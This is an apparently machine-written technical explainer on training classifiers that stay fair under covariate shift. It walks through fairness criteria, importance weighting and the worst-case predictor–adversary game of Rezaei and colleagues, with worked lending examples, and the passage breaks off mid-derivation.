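# Worst-case fairness against an adversary constrained by source data and target group marginals

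## Why a classifier that is fair on its training data can be unfair elsewhere

A classifier is a rule that predicts an unknown yes-or-no outcome for a person from recorded facts. Lenders use classifiers to predict who will repay a loan, and some American courts use them to predict who will be arrested again. Because a classifier can serve one group worse than another, researchers have developed training methods that equalise the treatment of groups by some stated measure. Most of these methods assume that the people the classifier is later used on resemble the people in the training data. Research on fairness under distribution shift drops that assumption.

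Suppose a lender has years of repayment records from one region and starts lending in another. It has only applications from the new region, because nobody there has had time to repay or default. The lender wants a rule that is fair in the new region, but it can check fairness only in the old one.

The population that supplied the labelled records is the source distribution. The population on which the lender will use the rule is the target distribution. For each person, write x for the features on file (income, type of work and so on), a for the group, which is 1 or 0, and y for the label, which is 1 if the person repays. The lender sees x, a and y in the source, but only x and a in the target. Under covariate shift the mix of people differs between the two, while any two people with the same features and group have the same chance of repaying wherever they live:

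P_src(x, a, y) = P_src(x, a) · P(y | x, a)

P_trg(x, a, y) = P_trg(x, a) · P(y | x, a)

The last factor is the same in both lines. *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift* (Rezaei, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two areas with different shares of women among loan applicants. The paper assumes that applicants with the same information on file are equally likely to repay in either area.

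This is an assumption about the world, and it can be false. If a large employer closes in the new region and applicants with perfectly ordinary files begin to default, the last factor has changed. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, call that concept shift, and they think most real shifts mix several kinds of change. (They would also describe the two lines above as a compound of covariate and demographic shift, because group membership moves along with the features. Rezaei and colleagues use "covariate shift" for the whole.)

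### Three ways to compare groups

Ŷ is the rule's guess, and Ŷ = 1 means that the lender approves the loan. The true positive rate is the approval rate among people who would repay, and the false positive rate is the approval rate among people who would not. The chapter *Classification* in the online textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan defines both. The usual group fairness criteria compare these kinds of rates across groups.

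Demographic parity requires the lender to approve the same share of each group, whatever happens to the loans afterwards:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)

Equalized opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so that a person who would repay has the same chance of a loan in either group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1)

Equalized odds adds equal false positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 0)

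In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalized odds partly because a perfect predictor always satisfies it. A perfect predictor violates demographic parity whenever the groups repay at different rates. Barrainkua and colleagues point out that a lender can also meet demographic parity by approving members of the worse-off group at random. Criteria that use the outcome Y avoid this, but they assume the recorded outcomes are correct.

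For equalized opportunity, the signed gap is the true positive rate of group 1 minus that of group 0. Its absolute value is the difference of equalized opportunity (DEO), which is zero when the criterion holds exactly.

Suppose the lender approves everyone with a salaried job and rejects everyone who is self-employed. Suppose also that it once lent to every applicant in the source region, so it knows whether the people its new rule would reject repaid their loans. Real lenders seldom know this. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) uses credit default as a standard case of biased data, because banks have default records only for customers who got credit. In this invented example, each group has 100 applicants in each region.

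| | Source, group 1 | Source, group 0 | Target, group 1 | Target, group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried (approved) | 60, of whom 48 repay | 50, of whom 40 repay | 60, of whom 48 repay | 20, of whom 16 repay |
| Self-employed (rejected) | 40, of whom 12 would repay | 50, of whom 10 would repay | 40, of whom 12 would repay | 80, of whom 16 would repay |
| Share approved | 60% | 50% | 60% | 20% |
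| True positive rate | 48/60 = 80% | 40/50 = 80% | 48/60 = 80% | 16/32 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 12/40 = 30% | 10/50 = 20% | 12/40 = 30% | 4/68 = 6% |

In the source region the rule satisfies equalized opportunity exactly, though it fails demographic parity and equalized odds. The lender uses the same rule in the target region, and repayment rates there are also the same, at 80% for salaried members of group 0 and 20% for self-employed members. But group 0 contains many more self-employed people in the target region. The rule rejects all of them, and they now make up half of the group's members who would repay. The true positive rate of group 0 therefore drops to 50%, and the signed gap goes from 0 to 0.30.

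### What the missing labels hide

The lender can check for demographic parity before it lends. It runs the rule on the new applications and counts the approvals in each group. If it finds 60 in one group and 20 in the other, it can adjust the rule until the counts match. Rezaei and colleagues treat demographic parity on the target as a linear constraint on the predictor during training, and the lender can evaluate that constraint from features and groups alone.

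The true positive rate is the share of would-be repayers whom the lender approves, and the applications do not show who would repay. In the target region, the lender approved 20 applicants from group 0 and rejected 80. If all 20 approved applicants repay and none of the 80 would have, the true positive rate is 100%. If none of the 20 repays and some of the 80 would have, it is zero. The applications alone are consistent with either rate and anything in between. They do not determine the false positive rate either, so they cannot show whether the classifier satisfies equalized odds.

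With two job types and 50 people in each, covariate shift lets the lender carry repayment rates over from the source. Salaried members of group 0 repay 80% of the time and self-employed members 20%, so the lender can calculate the 50% figure without waiting for repayments. But real files have dozens of features, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, so most target applicants have no exact match in the source data. P(y | x, a) may well be the same in both regions, but the lender has only a model of it, fitted to source data. The difficulty is greatest for kinds of people who are rare in the source and common in the target, and these are the people whose share of applicants grows under the shift.

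### The German credit demonstration

Rezaei and colleagues illustrate the problem with the German credit data, a public set of 1,000 loan records with 20 features. They computed each record's position on the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of features along which the records differ most. They then drew source and target samples of 400 records each, favouring different parts of that scale, at three strengths of shift. In the weakest shift, the samples nearly coincide, with means of −0.26 for the source and −0.19 for the target. The source and target means are 0.53 and −0.71 in the middle shift, and 0.97 and −0.84 in the strongest. The standard deviations lie between about 0.5 and 1, so the middle and strongest shifts are large.

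On each pair of samples, Rezaei and colleagues tried two established ways of equalising true positive rates. The post-processing method of Hardt, Price and Srebro adjusts a finished classifier's decisions group by group. The other method is a logistic regression with the fairness requirement built into its training. Both make the correction on source data and do not account for the shift. The researchers then measured DEO between the genders on the target sample, and for both methods it grew overall as the shift grew. The gaps are modest, since the chart's scale runs only to 0.08, or eight percentage points. The invented lender's gap of 30 points is greatly exaggerated by comparison.

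The word "gender" is misleading here, though. Fabris and colleagues (2022) found in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* that nobody can recover the applicants' sex from these records. The original documentation was wrong. The file combines sex with marital status in one column, and a single code covers both single men and women who are or have been married. The corrected version of the data, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), confirms the overlap. The records also date from 1973 to 1975, cover only people who received loans, and contain a far higher share of bad credits (300 of the 1,000) than the bank really had. The demonstration therefore shows that a correction made on one sample can fail on another for two groups defined by this column, but it is very weak evidence about men and women applying for credit.

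A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a similar failure outside this benchmark. A fairness correction worked as intended in the environment where its developers built it but made fairness slightly worse in a new one.

### Importance weighting and its weak spot

The standard remedy for covariate shift is to reweight the source records until they resemble the target. Each source person counts in proportion to how much more common that kind of person is in the target. For any quantity f that depends on features, group and label,

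E_trg[f(X, A, Y)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ [P_trg(xᵢ, aᵢ) / P_src(xᵢ, aᵢ)] · f(xᵢ, aᵢ, yᵢ)

where the sum runs over the n labelled source records. The fraction is the importance weight. (The density ratio P_src/P_trg, which the worst-case method uses, is its inverse.)

In the invented example, the number of salaried people in group 0 falls from 50 in the source data to 20 in the target data, so each salaried source record gets a weight of 20/50 = 0.4. The number of self-employed people rises from 50 to 80, so each of their records gets a weight of 1.6. The 40 salaried repayers then count as 16, and so do the 10 self-employed repayers, so the lender correctly estimates a true positive rate of 16/32, or 50%, without using any target labels.

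If every kind of person in the target has some chance of appearing in the source, the estimate converges to the true value as the number of records grows. With a fixed number of records, it can be far off. If group 0 in the source instead had 99 salaried people and one self-employed person, that one person would carry a weight of 80 and represent four fifths of the group in the target region. The true positive rate would still be 50%, but the lender would estimate it at 17% (16 approved repayers out of 96) if that person repaid and 100% if they defaulted.

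Cortes, Mansour and Mohri describe the same effect with continuous data. When the target is ten times as spread out as the source, the largest weight in a sample grows almost as fast as the sample itself, so a few extreme points still dominate however many records are added. Practitioners often cap the weights. In Cortes and colleagues' test, capping changed nothing until it reached the largest 1% of the weights, and then it made the results worse. That makes sense, because a large weight that is correct belongs to a kind of person who is common in the target.

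### How bad is it for two Gaussians?

Rezaei and colleagues motivate their method by the fragility of importance weighting. They say that the error on a finite sample is only sure to be bounded if the average importance weight over the target is finite. This condition holds for two Gaussian distributions with equal variance and slightly different means, although they mistakenly say that it fails even in this case.

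The calculation is short. Let the source have mean 0 and the target mean m, both with variance σ². Dividing one bell curve by the other gives the weight

w(x) = exp(mx/σ² − m²/(2σ²))

The average of w over the target equals the average of w² over the source, because weighting by w is what turns a source average into a target average. And for a Gaussian with mean 0, the average of exp(tx) is exp(t²σ²/2). Squaring w gives t = 2m/σ², so

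E_src[w²] = exp(2m²/σ²) · exp(−m²/σ²) = exp(m²/σ²)

The mean squared weight is finite for every m. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) gives a general formula for Gaussians that produces the same value. The mean squared weight is about 2.7 when the means are one standard deviation apart, 55 at two, and 8,100 at three.

The individual weights, however, have no upper bound, because w(x) grows without limit as x grows. Cortes and colleagues use this pair of Gaussians as their example of unbounded weights, which may be where the mistake came from, but they also prove that importance weighting still has a guarantee when the mean squared weight is finite. The guaranteed error shrinks like n^(−3/8), somewhat more slowly than the n^(−1/2) that bounded weights would give. Cosma Shalizi explains in his *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"*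 (2012) that the guarantee survives because the enormous weights belong to values of x that hardly ever occur under either distribution. In his example, the means are 0.05 standard deviations apart and the formula gives a mean squared weight of 1.0025. For such a pair, importance weighting is almost as good as having labelled target data. More recently, *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) proved that the Gaussian case stays manageable even when the weights are estimated.

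Error bounds that depend on the largest importance weight are useless here, but they still appear in papers. *Fairness under Covariate Shift* (2023) gives a bound for importance weighting that depends on both the variance of the weights and their maximum.

The mean squared weight becomes infinite once the target's variance reaches twice the source's, according to the formula in *Practical and Consistent Estimation of f-Divergences* (2019). Cortes and colleagues tested both sides of this limit with mixtures of Gaussians in two dimensions. When the source's standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's, just inside the limit, the classifier learned fairly quickly. When it was 0.3 times the target's, the error was still close to 50% after 5,000 training records, about the same as random guessing.

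Correcting the mistake weakens the case for another method less than one might expect, because a finite mean squared weight can still be too large for reweighting to be useful. A common rule of thumb divides the number of records by the mean squared weight to estimate how many unweighted records would be equally informative. By this rule, a thousand source records are equivalent to about 370 when the source and target means are one standard deviation apart, 18 at two, and less than one at three. For the German samples, if one treats the principal component as Gaussian and uses the reported means and standard deviations, the mean squared weight is about 1.02 for the weakest shift, 16 for the middle one and 15 for the strongest. The strongest shift is no worse than the middle one because its target sample has a small spread. At the two larger shifts, 400 source records are therefore only about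 as informative as 25 unweighted ones, and splitting them by group and selecting the people who repaid leaves even fewer.

### Optimising for the worst case

Importance weighting relies on a single estimate of the target, even where that estimate depends on one borrower. Distributional robustness instead collects all the distributions consistent with the available evidence into an uncertainty set, and chooses the rule with the smallest maximum expected loss over that set. For the lender with one self-employed borrower on record, the set would contain target regions where such people nearly always repay and regions where they nearly never do, and the lender would look for a rule that performs acceptably in all of them. If the set is too large, the rule needlessly loses accuracy by guarding against absurd possibilities, and if it is too small, the real target may lie outside it and the guarantee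 does not apply. According to *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024), methods of this family usually build the set from subsets of the training data or from small perturbations around it. Rezaei and colleagues instead keep the target's features and groups exactly as observed, and let an adversary choose only the missing labels.

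## How the worst-case fairness violation is defined

Rezaei and colleagues set up training as a game between a predictor P and an adversary Q. For each person in the target, P gives a probability p of a positive label, and Q gives its own probability q. The real labels are unknown, so the definition uses Q's labels to score P, and Q chooses the labels that make P's score worst. Training looks for the P with the best worst-case score.

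Because Q controls only the labels, the 20 salaried applicants among the 100 from group 0 in the new region stay salaried in every distribution that Q may choose. (A lender therefore gets no protection if next year's applicants look different from the ones on file.)

### The definition in full

In the notation used so far, Definition 1 of the paper is

min over P, max over Q: E_trg,Q[−log P(Y | X, A)] + μ · E_trg,Q,P[f(A, Y, Ŷ)]

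where Q must satisfy

Ξ: E_src,Q[φ(X, Y)] = E_src[φ(X, Y)]

Γ: E_trg,Q[g_k(A, Y)] = g̃_k, for k = 0 and k = 1

The subscripts show where each variable comes from. E_trg,Q is an average in which the features and groups come from the target and the labels Y come from Q. E_trg,Q,P is the same average, with the decision Ŷ drawn from P. E_src,Q averages over the people in the source using labels from Q, while E_src uses their recorded labels.

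For equalized opportunity, g_k(A, Y) equals 1 for a member of group k with a positive label and 0 for everyone else. Its average over the target is the target group marginal, and g̃_k is the estimate of it. The weighting function f is

f(A, Y, Ŷ) = 1/g̃_1 if A = 1, Y = 1 and Ŷ = 1

f(A, Y, Ŷ) = −1/g̃_0 if A = 0, Y = 1 and Ŷ = 1

f(A, Y, Ŷ) = 0 otherwise

The objective starts with the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that P gave to the label. If P gives someone 0.8, the loss is 0.22 when the label is positive and 1.61 when it is negative. A wrong prediction made with 99% confidence costs 4.6, and the cost has no ceiling, so a predictor facing an adversary has good reason to hedge. Because Q assigns probabilities too, each person's expected loss is

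−q · log p − (1 − q) · log(1 − p)

With μ = 0 and without Γ, only this loss and the source constraint remain, which gives the robust bias-aware classifier (RBA) from Liu and Ziebart's *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* (2014).

The other half of the objective is the signed gap, as Q's labels would have it. Written with p and q, the average of f is

(1/g̃_1) · E_trg[1{A=1} · q · p] − (1/g̃_0) · E_trg[1{A=0} · q · p]

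where 1{A=1} is 1 for members of group 1 and 0 for everyone else. Each product q · p is the chance that the person is positive and that P also approves them. Dividing by the share of the target who are positive members of the group turns the sum into a true positive rate.

This true positive rate is the average score among the positives, as if the lender approved each applicant at random with probability p. Taskesen, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributionally Robust Approach to Fair Classification*, call the fairness criterion based on this rate probabilistic equalized opportunity, to distinguish it from the version for a lender who approves everyone above a cut-off. The two criteria can disagree badly. If the applicants who would repay all score 0.9 in group 1 and 0.6 in group 0, a cut-off of 0.5 approves all of them, so the cut-off version shows no gap, but the groups' average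 scores differ by 0.3.

The penalty weight μ sets how much a gap counts relative to inaccuracy. It multiplies the signed gap, so when μ is positive and group 0 already has the higher true positive rate, the gap term is negative and P can lower its objective by favouring group 0 even more. The sign of μ therefore has to be the one that penalises the gap the classifier would otherwise have. Rezaei and colleagues search for the weight at which the gap under Q is zero. Taskesen and colleagues avoid the problem by penalising the absolute value of the gap.

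### Fixing how many positives each group has

A true positive rate is a fraction, and the unknown labels appear in both its top and its bottom:

TPR_1 = E_trg[1{A=1} · q · p] / E_trg[1{A=1} · q]

Γ fixes the denominator by requiring the share of positives under Q to be g̃_1 in group 1 and g̃_0 in group 0. Q can still change which members of each group are positive, but not how many.

Suppose the target has 200 people in two groups of 100. In each group, half the members are positive, and P gives 50 people a score of 0.8 and the other 50 a score of 0.2. Each target group marginal is then 50/200 = 0.25, so the weights in f are 4 and −4. A positive member of group 1 with a score of 0.8 adds 4 × 0.8/200 = 0.8/50 to the gap term, which is that person's contribution to the average score of the group's 50 positives.

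With Γ as the only constraint, all 50 positives in a group can be high scorers under Q, which gives a true positive rate of 0.8. They can also all be low scorers, which gives a rate of 0.2, or any mixture of the two. Q can differ between the groups, so the signed gap can lie anywhere from −0.6 to 0.6. The classifier may therefore be perfectly fair or very unfair, even though both groups have the same scores and the same share of positives.

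The fixed denominator also makes the penalty linear in Q. Suppose one guess at group 1's labels gives a rate of 0.8 and another gives 0.2, both with 50 positives. Averaging the two guesses person by person gives a rate of 0.5, halfway between. Without Γ, the number of positives could differ between guesses. If the first guess had one positive with a score of 0.8 and the second had 50 with scores of 0.2, the averaged guess would contain half an expected positive at 0.8 and 25 at 0.2, giving a rate of about 0.21. A linear objective is much easier to maximise, and the solution of the game relies on this linearity.

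Wang, Nguyen and Hanasusanto (2021), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification with Fairness Constraints*, also hold the share of people in each combination of group and label at its value in the training data, so that conditional averages such as true positive rates become linear functions of the distribution. Their adversary can alter features as well as labels. Taskesen and colleagues impose the same restriction. It is no stronger than Γ, even though it fixes four shares (two groups times two labels) and Γ fixes two. The target's group sizes are already fixed, so fixing the number of positives in a group also fixes the number of negatives.

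The problem is harder when the denominator is not fixed. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) studies disparities when some outcomes are missing. In that setting, the gap among positives is a difference between two fractions whose numerators and denominators both depend on the unknown outcomes, and the paper gives bounds that may be wider than the evidence requires.

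Keeping the weights 1/g̃_1 and −1/g̃_0 but dropping Γ would be even worse. Q could label everyone in group 1 positive and nobody in group 0. The formula would then give a gap of 1.0 in the example, although group 1's true positive rate would be 0.5 and group 0 would have no positives, so its rate would be undefined. An adversary that chooses every label in the target needs a tighter constraint than the one in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (2023), which uses these weights without fixing the shares. The adversary in that paper may only reweight labelled records slightly, by an amount that shrinks as the number of records grows, so the shares cannot change much.

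Γ does not always narrow the range of possible rates. With 50 positives and 50 people at each score, the rate can still be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. If 80 of the 100 members were positive, at least 30 of them would have to be high scorers and at least 30 low scorers, so the rate could only lie between 0.425 and 0.575.

### The worst case is a weighted sum

Q maximises the log loss and the weighted gap together, so it doesn't necessarily produce the largest gap, despite the name "worst-case fairness violation". A change to Q that increases one can reduce the other.

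In the example under Γ alone, with P's scores fixed, the log loss is largest when P is always wrong. Q then labels the low scorers positive and the high scorers negative in both groups. Both true positive rates are 0.2, so the gap is zero. To open a gap of 0.6, Q would have to label the high scorers in group 1 positive and the low scorers negative. P would then be right about everyone in that group, and the average loss over the target would fall by 0.69. The wider gap adds 0.6μ to the objective, so the change raises the objective only if μ is above about 1.16.

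P would not keep such scores against such an adversary. With so little information, its scores would move towards 0.5 for everyone. But in general, when the penalty weight is small, Q may mainly make P inaccurate and produce a much smaller gap than the constraints allow. The gap measured under Q is therefore not an upper bound on the possible gap.

### What the source data pin down

The source constraint Ξ ties Q to the labelled records. Q must be a single rule that assigns a probability to each combination of features and group, and under the covariate shift assumption the same rule applies in both populations. When applied to the people in the source, Q must reproduce certain averages that the lender can compute from real repayments.

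The function φ determines which averages. Rezaei and colleagues describe a typical choice that multiplies each feature by the label:

φ(x, y) = [x₁y, x₂y, …, x_m y]

If x₁ is 1 for salaried people and 0 for others, Q must produce the right number of salaried repayers in the source. If x₂ is income, the repayers' incomes must add up to the right total. Many choices of Q can still meet these conditions, since three repayers earning 20,000 each contribute as much to the total as one earning 60,000.

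Suppose now that high and low scorers in the example are recognisable from a feature on file, and that in the source 80% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers are positive. If the source data pin these rates separately in each group, Q has no freedom left. Each group has 40 positives among its high scorers and 10 among its low scorers, so its true positive rate is

(40 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.2) / 50 = 0.68

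and the gap is zero. Suppose instead that the source pins only group 1, perhaps because it contains hardly anyone from group 0. Group 1's rate stays at 0.68 while group 0's can still be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. The gap then runs from −0.12 to 0.48. The range is lopsided because 0.68 is already near the top of what a group can reach, so Q can do more damage by lowering group 0's rate than by raising it.

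The printed feature function permits a case between these. It uses x and y but not the group a, so Ξ need not constrain each group separately. If the source has equal numbers of each kind of person, the constraint fixes the label rate of all high scorers at 0.8, but not the rate within each group. Under Q, every high scorer in group 1 can be positive, but only 60% of those in group 0. Γ then requires that none of the low scorers in group 1 be positive and that 40% of those in group 0 be positive, so the pooled rate for low scorers is still 0.2. The true positive rates are then 0.80 for group 1 and 0.56 for group 0.

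| What limits Q's labels | True positive rate, group 1 | True positive rate, group 0 | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Γ alone | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.20 to 0.80 | −0.60 to 0.60 |
| Γ, with label rates pinned in group 1 only | 0.68 | 0.20 to 0.80 | −0.12 to 0.48 |
| Γ, with label rates pinned for both groups pooled | 0.56 to 0.80 | 0.56 to 0.80 | −0.24 to 0.24 |
| Γ, with label rates pinned in each group | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 |

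The researchers may have included the group in x when they ran the method. *Distributionally-Robust and Specification-Robust Fairness for Machine Learning* (Memarrast, 2023), a thesis by one of the co-authors, reports that they did so in earlier experiments without a shift, and it restates the definition for covariate shift unchanged. Adding the group as one more feature would constrain the total number of positives in group 1 of the source, but that total is already right in the pooled example, and the gap could still reach 0.24. To close the gap, φ would have to include products of group and feature, such as an entry that is 1 only for high scorers in group 1 with a positive label.

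Richer features also tighten the constraint. The paper allows squares and products of features, though its experiments use only the plain list. COMPAS, a set of records on 6,167 criminal defendants, has 10 features, and each target sample contains about 2,500 people. If each feature enters as a single number, only 12 equations, ten from Ξ and two from Γ, constrain the guesses for all the people in a sample.

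Liu and Ziebart had already shown in two dimensions how much the choice of features matters. With plain features, their robust classifier's predictions were very uncertain in the densest part of the target, and adding squares and products made them more confident there. They advise choosing features that keep the robust model from being confident only where the target has few people. Their plain list also contains the label by itself, which fixes the overall number of positives in the source and would rule out swapping three modest earners for one rich one. The formula in the 2021 paper has no such entry, but some sets of features supply it implicitly, such as an indicator for salaried and another for self-employed that add up to one for everybody.

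No choice of features constrains Q much on groups that are rare or absent in the source. Suppose one kind of applicant makes up 1% of the source and 40% of the target. Q can change the labels of this entire group in the target while disturbing only 1% of the records used to compute the source averages, and it can often offset that disturbance by slightly adjusting other labels. In practice Ξ is a little looser still, because training penalises large parameters, which amounts to letting Q miss the source averages by a small margin.

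### How well anyone knows the target group marginals

The phrase "group marginals on target" makes g̃_k look like something the lender can count. Half of it is. The target group marginal is a product:

P_trg(A = k, Y = 1) = P_trg(A = k) · P_trg(Y = 1 | A = k)

The lender observes the group's size but not its share of positives, which depends on the missing labels. Wang and colleagues and Taskesen and colleagues can count the corresponding shares because they have labelled data from the population they care about. Rezaei and colleagues have to estimate the shares, so they first train RBA with no fairness penalty and use its predictions as provisional labels. Averaging those predictions over the target gives g̃_1 and g̃_0.

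Taking the marginals g̃_k from RBA's predictions ensures that the uncertainty set is not empty, provided that RBA uses the same features. Those predictions match the source averages by construction and the marginals by definition, so they satisfy both Ξ and Γ. A figure from elsewhere, such as a national repayment rate for the group, might contradict the source constraint.

The drawback of RBA is its caution. Liu and Ziebart designed it to become less certain as the density ratio P_src/P_trg falls, and it predicts exactly 0.5 where the source contains nobody like the person in question. The density ratio multiplies the log-odds, so if the fitted parameters give 0.2 for a kind of person equally common in both populations, they would give 0.33 if that kind were half as common in the source as in the target, and 0.47 if it were a tenth as common. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General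 Losses and Feature Views* (2017) acknowledges that the original classifier may lose predictive power where the density ratio is low, particularly when there are many features.

Averaging these cautious predictions gives a poor estimate of how many positives a group has, even though the caution is sensible for a single prediction. If a group makes up half the target and 20% of its members are really positive, its target group marginal is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. But if the source data is so sparse that RBA gives nearly everyone 0.5, the estimate is about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. To satisfy Γ, Q must then label about half the group positive when only a fifth are. The estimate is too low for a group in which most people are positive, and about right if the true share is one half.

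An error of this kind can remove the real labels from the uncertainty set altogether. Let that group have 100 members, 20 of whom score 0.8 and 80 of whom score 0.2, and let the 20 real positives be exactly the 20 high scorers. The real true positive rate is 0.8. But Q must find 50 positives, so at least 30 of them have to be low scorers, and the highest rate it can produce is

(20 × 0.8 + 30 × 0.2) / 50 = 0.44

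With the correct count of 20, Q could have reached 0.8. Here the adversary is meant to be pessimistic, but its constraints exclude the actual case, so P may pass its test while a large gap goes unnoticed. The groups most at risk are those that the source represents badly, which are often the groups that prompt concern about fairness under a shift.

If one applied f to the real labels, the error would multiply each group's true positive rate by the ratio of its real marginal to its estimated one, here 0.10/0.25 = 0.4. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) derives the same correction factor for a related problem, in which a decision-maker sees real outcomes only for people it accepted and must fill in the rest. When the factor is the same in both groups, it shrinks the gap between their rates, and a gap of zero remains zero. When the factors differ, they can create a gap or hide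 one. For example, two groups with real rates of 0.6 and factors of 0.4 and 1 would appear to have rates of 0.24 and 0.6.

Definition 1 does not allow for any of this, because Γ is an exact equation. Wang and colleagues describe an extension of their method that lets the marginals vary too. The lender can only guess its marginals, so it seems to need such slack more than people who can count theirs. The drawback is that the denominators would vary again.

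### Equalized odds and demographic parity

Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, so the objective gets another gap term with its own penalty weight. The new term has the same form, with g_k(A, Y) equal to 1 for members of group k with negative labels. Rezaei and colleagues add a matching equation to Γ for the share of negatives in each group. If the estimate of that share comes from the same RBA predictions, the equation is redundant, because a group's positives and negatives must add up to its observed size.

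The extra criterion adds no freedom in choosing Q either. P's scores fix the average score in a group, and Γ fixes how many members are positive, so the average among the positives determines the average among the negatives. In the example of high and low scorers, these two averages always add up to 1. When Q is chosen so that the true positive rates are 0.8 and 0.2, the false positive rates are 0.2 and 0.8, and the gaps in the two rates are equal in size but opposite in direction. When the label rates are fixed in each group, both false positive rates are 0.32.

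Demographic parity, which the lender can check without labels, needs no Γ. Here g_k(A, Y) is 1 for every member of group k, so Q's labels drop out of the gap term and leave a linear constraint on P. In the example, the average score is 0.5 in both groups whatever the labels. The adversary still chooses Q's labels to raise the log loss, subject to Ξ, but μ is now an ordinary multiplier that the optimisation sets to enforce the constraint. The resulting classifier has the same form as one that Rezaei and other colleagues designed in 2020 for data without a shift, except that the constraint applies to the target. It is a logistic regression that satisfies parity by truncating probabilities. Memarrast illustrates this with invented data, where the classifier raises the lowest probabilities in one group and lowers the highest in the other.

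## How the game between predictor and adversary is solved

Solving Definition 1 means finding the best p for every applicant against the worst q for every applicant, where the constraints tie all the q's together. With 2,500 people in the target, the problem has 5,000 unknowns, but it reduces to one number per constraint plus a short equation for each person. The reduction is easiest to follow if we start from a game with neither shift nor fairness penalty and add each in turn.

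### The log-loss game

Suppose the predictor P must state the probability that an applicant will repay, knowing only that the true probability is between 0.6 and 0.9. The adversary Q chooses the true probability from that range. If P states 0.75, Q maximizes the expected log loss by choosing 0.6, which gives a loss of 0.73. If P states 0.6, the expected loss is 0.67 when Q chooses 0.6 and 0.55 when Q chooses 0.9, so the worst case is 0.67. No other prediction has a smaller worst-case loss. Both players therefore choose 0.6, the permitted value closest to 0.5.

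The same thing happens in general. For a fixed q, the expected log loss is smallest when p equals q. If Q had to move first, P would therefore copy it, and the remaining loss would be

H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)

This is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that peaks at q = 0.5. Q would choose the most uncertain labels that the constraints allow. The order of moves makes no difference, because the loss is convex in p and linear in q. P can therefore adopt the same probabilities even when it moves first. *Fairness for Robust Log Loss Classification* (Rezaei, Fathony and colleagues, 2019) credits this analysis to Topsøe (1979) and to Grünwald and Dawid (2004).

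Now let Q label a whole population, subject to the source constraint Ξ. The method of Lagrange multipliers attaches a number to each average that Q must reproduce and adds the weighted averages to the objective. If θ is the list of these numbers, the derivative in q is zero when

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ · Δφ

Here Δφ is φ(x, 1) − φ(x, 0), the change in the feature function when a person's label goes from negative to positive. For the plain feature list, it is x. The left side is the log-odds, or logit(p), which is 0 at p = 0.5, 1.39 at 0.8 and −1.39 at 0.2. The equation is ordinary logistic regression, the standard classifier for yes-or-no outcomes. The game shows why one might use it, since it has the smallest worst-case log loss of any classifier when those averages are all one trusts about the labels.

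### Adding the shift

RBA plays this game with the loss averaged over the target and the constraint averaged over the source. Raising q for one kind of applicant changes the entropy in proportion to how common that kind is in the target, and it disturbs the source averages in proportion to how common it is in the source. Balancing the two gives

logit(p) = r · θ · Δφ, where r = P_src(x, a) / P_trg(x, a)

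P and Q still coincide. Multiplying by r makes RBA cautious at low density ratios and more confident at high ones. Someone who scores 0.8 at r = 1 would score 0.98 at r = 3 with the same θ. Liu and Ziebart point out that the classifier satisfies the source data constraints mainly where the target has few people.

In their reply to the paper's reviewers, Liu and Ziebart say that the value of the game is an upper bound on the log loss in the target. If the density ratios and source averages are exact, the two are equal. For any person, −log P(y | x) is a constant minus r times θ · φ(x, y). The target average of r · θ · φ equals a source average, and Ξ fixes that average for every labelling Q may choose, including the real one. RBA's own uncertainty therefore correctly forecasts its average loss, which is unusual without target labels.

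### Adding fairness when the labels are known

The logistic regression with built-in fairness from the German credit demonstration comes from Rezaei and colleagues' earlier paper. It adds fairness to the version of the game with no shift. Training labels are available there, so a group's true positive rate is the average p among its known positives. Requiring equal rates is then a linear constraint on P that doesn't involve Q.

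Attach a multiplier ν to that constraint, and suppose that ν is positive. A known positive in group 1 then adds ν · p / s₁ to the objective, where s₁ is the share of training records that are positive members of group 1. This term does not contain q, so the derivative in q is the same as before and the score still follows the logistic formula. The penalty enters only by truncating it:

p = the smaller of the logistic score and s₁/ν, for positives in group 1

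p = the larger of the logistic score and 1 − s₀/ν, for positives in group 0

If ν is twice s₁, no score in the first line can exceed 0.5. The optimisation sets ν so that the two groups' averages are equal. It also refits θ, because P and Q are no longer the same.

The truncation applies to people who repaid, but nobody knows whether a new applicant will repay, so the classifier computes a score for each possible label and averages the two, weighting them by a probability that it derives from Q. Even with this step, training and testing took about 5 seconds on one split of a set of 45,222 income records, compared with 80 and 100 seconds for two rival methods.

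This approach fails at its first step under covariate shift because the positives in the target are unknown. Definition 1 takes them from Q, so the penalty contains the product q · p and appears in both derivatives.

### One equation per person

Rezaei and colleagues state the solution of the full game as Theorem 1. It follows from two derivatives. Once multipliers stand in for the constraints, each person in the target contributes

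−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p) + μFqp + q · (r θ · Δφ + λ_a)

and nothing else links one person to another. The symbols are as follows.

- F is 1/g̃_1 for members of group 1 and −1/g̃_0 for members of group 0, so μFqp is the person's share of the weighted gap.
- r, θ and Δφ have the same meaning as in RBA. There is one entry of θ for each source average.
- λ_a is the multiplier for the marginal constraint Γ in the person's own group. There are two of these, λ_1 and λ_0.

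Setting the derivative in q to zero gives

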